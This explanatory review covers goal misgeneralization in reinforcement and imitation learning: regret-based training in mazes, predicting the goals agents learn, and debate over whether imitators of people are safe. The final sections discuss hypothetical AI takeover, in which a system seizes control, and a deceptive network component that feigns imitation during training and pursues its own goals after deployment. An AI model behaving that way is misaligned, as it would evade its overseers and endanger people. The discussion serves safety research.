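Minimax training minimizes a policy's worst regret across all levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret in levels with the cheese elsewhere, so an adversary that picks the training levels keeps choosing those until the mouse learns to look for cheese. A policy within ε of the best minimax result has an expected score within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels, however rare those levels were in training. The main proof assumes that the policy observes the whole level.

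The researchers compared ordinary and regret-based training in three maze games. Agents trained the ordinary way pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training levels in two of the games and about 1% in the third. In the game with the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels. The most flexible of these methods also edits levels to create new ones. When the researchers gave it the exact best score for each level, it worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to 0.001%.

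In practice, a program has to estimate the best possible score, for instance from the highest score so far. With this estimate, the flexible method did worse than ordinary training in a game of keys and chests. The agent rarely happened to reach a high score in the distinguishing levels, so the estimates were misleading.

Behavioral cloning lacks the reward that both terms of the regret formula require. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that this reward is reliable in unusual levels. A possible substitute is the rate at which the clone disagrees with the expert, and a program could search for the levels where that rate is highest. De Haan and colleagues did something similar when they asked the expert about states where their candidate policies disagreed. The expert would have to respond in newly invented levels, which is easy for a game-playing program but difficult for a human driver.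 The tools that generate and edit levels need no reward, so engineers could use them unchanged with cloned policies.

### Predicting a goal from the training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict which goal an agent will learn. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents on another object as well. To test the 108 agents in this main set, they put each one in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 runs per pair.

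The agents' choices were fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modeled the choice between two objects as

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required this, because these agents had never had to choose between two objects. Shape generally influenced their choices more than color. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a simpler test, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The dominant feature may therefore depend on the particular shapes and colors.

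Agents also continued to value features of their first object after training on a second one. A feature that both objects shared gained value, while the new feature gained less than it would have otherwise. Brown and Young reproduce these effects with latent policy gradients, a method that describes an agent by ten numbers, one for the value of each feature. It simulates how training changes these numbers until the agent values the training object enough to pursue it reliably.

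A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose all features start at 0, are equally easy to learn, and share each change equally, and training continues until the object's features add up to 4:

| Training history | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

After the first stage, a red diamond is already worth 2, so the second stage adds only 2 more, 1 for red and 1 for the diamond shape. The diamond shape ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. This agent would prefer a red cross, worth 5, to the red diamond it trained on last, worth 4.

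The full method also estimates how readily the agents pick up each feature and which features they confuse. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, and it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. The experiments covered one type of maze and one learning algorithm, with a single training run for each history.

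Researchers could measure a clone's preferences in the same way without a reward, because the test only records where the policy goes. The prediction method does use the reward, since it simulates an agent learning to earn more of it. A version for cloning could use the log loss instead. For an expert that always goes to the training object, the log loss would change the ten numbers in the same direction, because making the expert's choice more probable also means raising that object's value. But the loss keeps falling as the value rises, so the simulation would need a different stopping rule.

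### Why imitators of people might be safe

If imitators can acquire wrong goals, advanced ones might be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a highly advanced system trained by supervised learning to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, which an advanced imitator should not be.

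Cohen and Hutter then reply to six arguments for the opposite conclusion. One, by David Krueger, resembles the problem of several rules fitting the same data. Krueger argues that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", so a learner might adopt it. The best possible way might include seizing control of everything that could interfere. Cohen and Hutter respond that no human has ever acted optimally in this extreme sense, so even very careful human work looks different from optimal behavior. They add that a rule that switched between human and optimal behavior would be a cumbersome explanation of all the data.

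This reply is strong when the recordings show human limits and mistakes, because those are counterexamples to the optimal rule, like the frames in which the driver brakes before the light comes on. It is weaker for a narrow task in which every demonstration looks flawless, because the two rules may fit those demonstrations almost equally well.

Another of the six arguments is that a network might contain a deceptive part with its own goals. This part would imitate people during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and then pursue its goals after deployment. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part would have no particular reason to believe in a world that continues after its computation ends. During training, its only useful job would be to approve the output of another part that does the imitating. A constant "yes" would do that job as well, so further training should tend to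 gradually remove the deceptive part. They admit that this reply is not decisive and depends on the design of the network.

Their main argument also has a weakness. No one has ever gained total control over humanity, but no one has ever been able to, so we have little evidence of what people would do with that ability. A powerful imitator would be in a situation that no demonstration covers, and a policy that imitates people perfectly on familiar data may not act as they would there. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that human text also contains malicious behavior and the pursuit of power, and that an AI might be able to act faster and on a larger scale than the people it learned from. It considers getting imitators to behave well in all contexts an open problem.

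An imitator could respond to unfamiliar situations by asking for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose a learner that deliberately underestimates each action's probability and uses the leftover probability to consult the demonstrator. Suppose its two plausible models of a driver give braking probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. It could brake with probability 0.6, continue with probability 0.1, and ask the driver with the remaining 0.3. It asks less often as it learns, and the researchers prove limits on how likely it is to cause events that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. Plain behavioral cloning cannot do this, because the demonstrator is absent once the recordings are complete.

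The safety argument also covers only pure imitators. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe today's leading language models as reinforcement learning agents penalized for departing too far from a purely predictive model. They argue that this penalty does not reliably prevent bad behavior. An engineer who adds rewards to an imitator therefore can't assume it remains as safe as the people it learned from.
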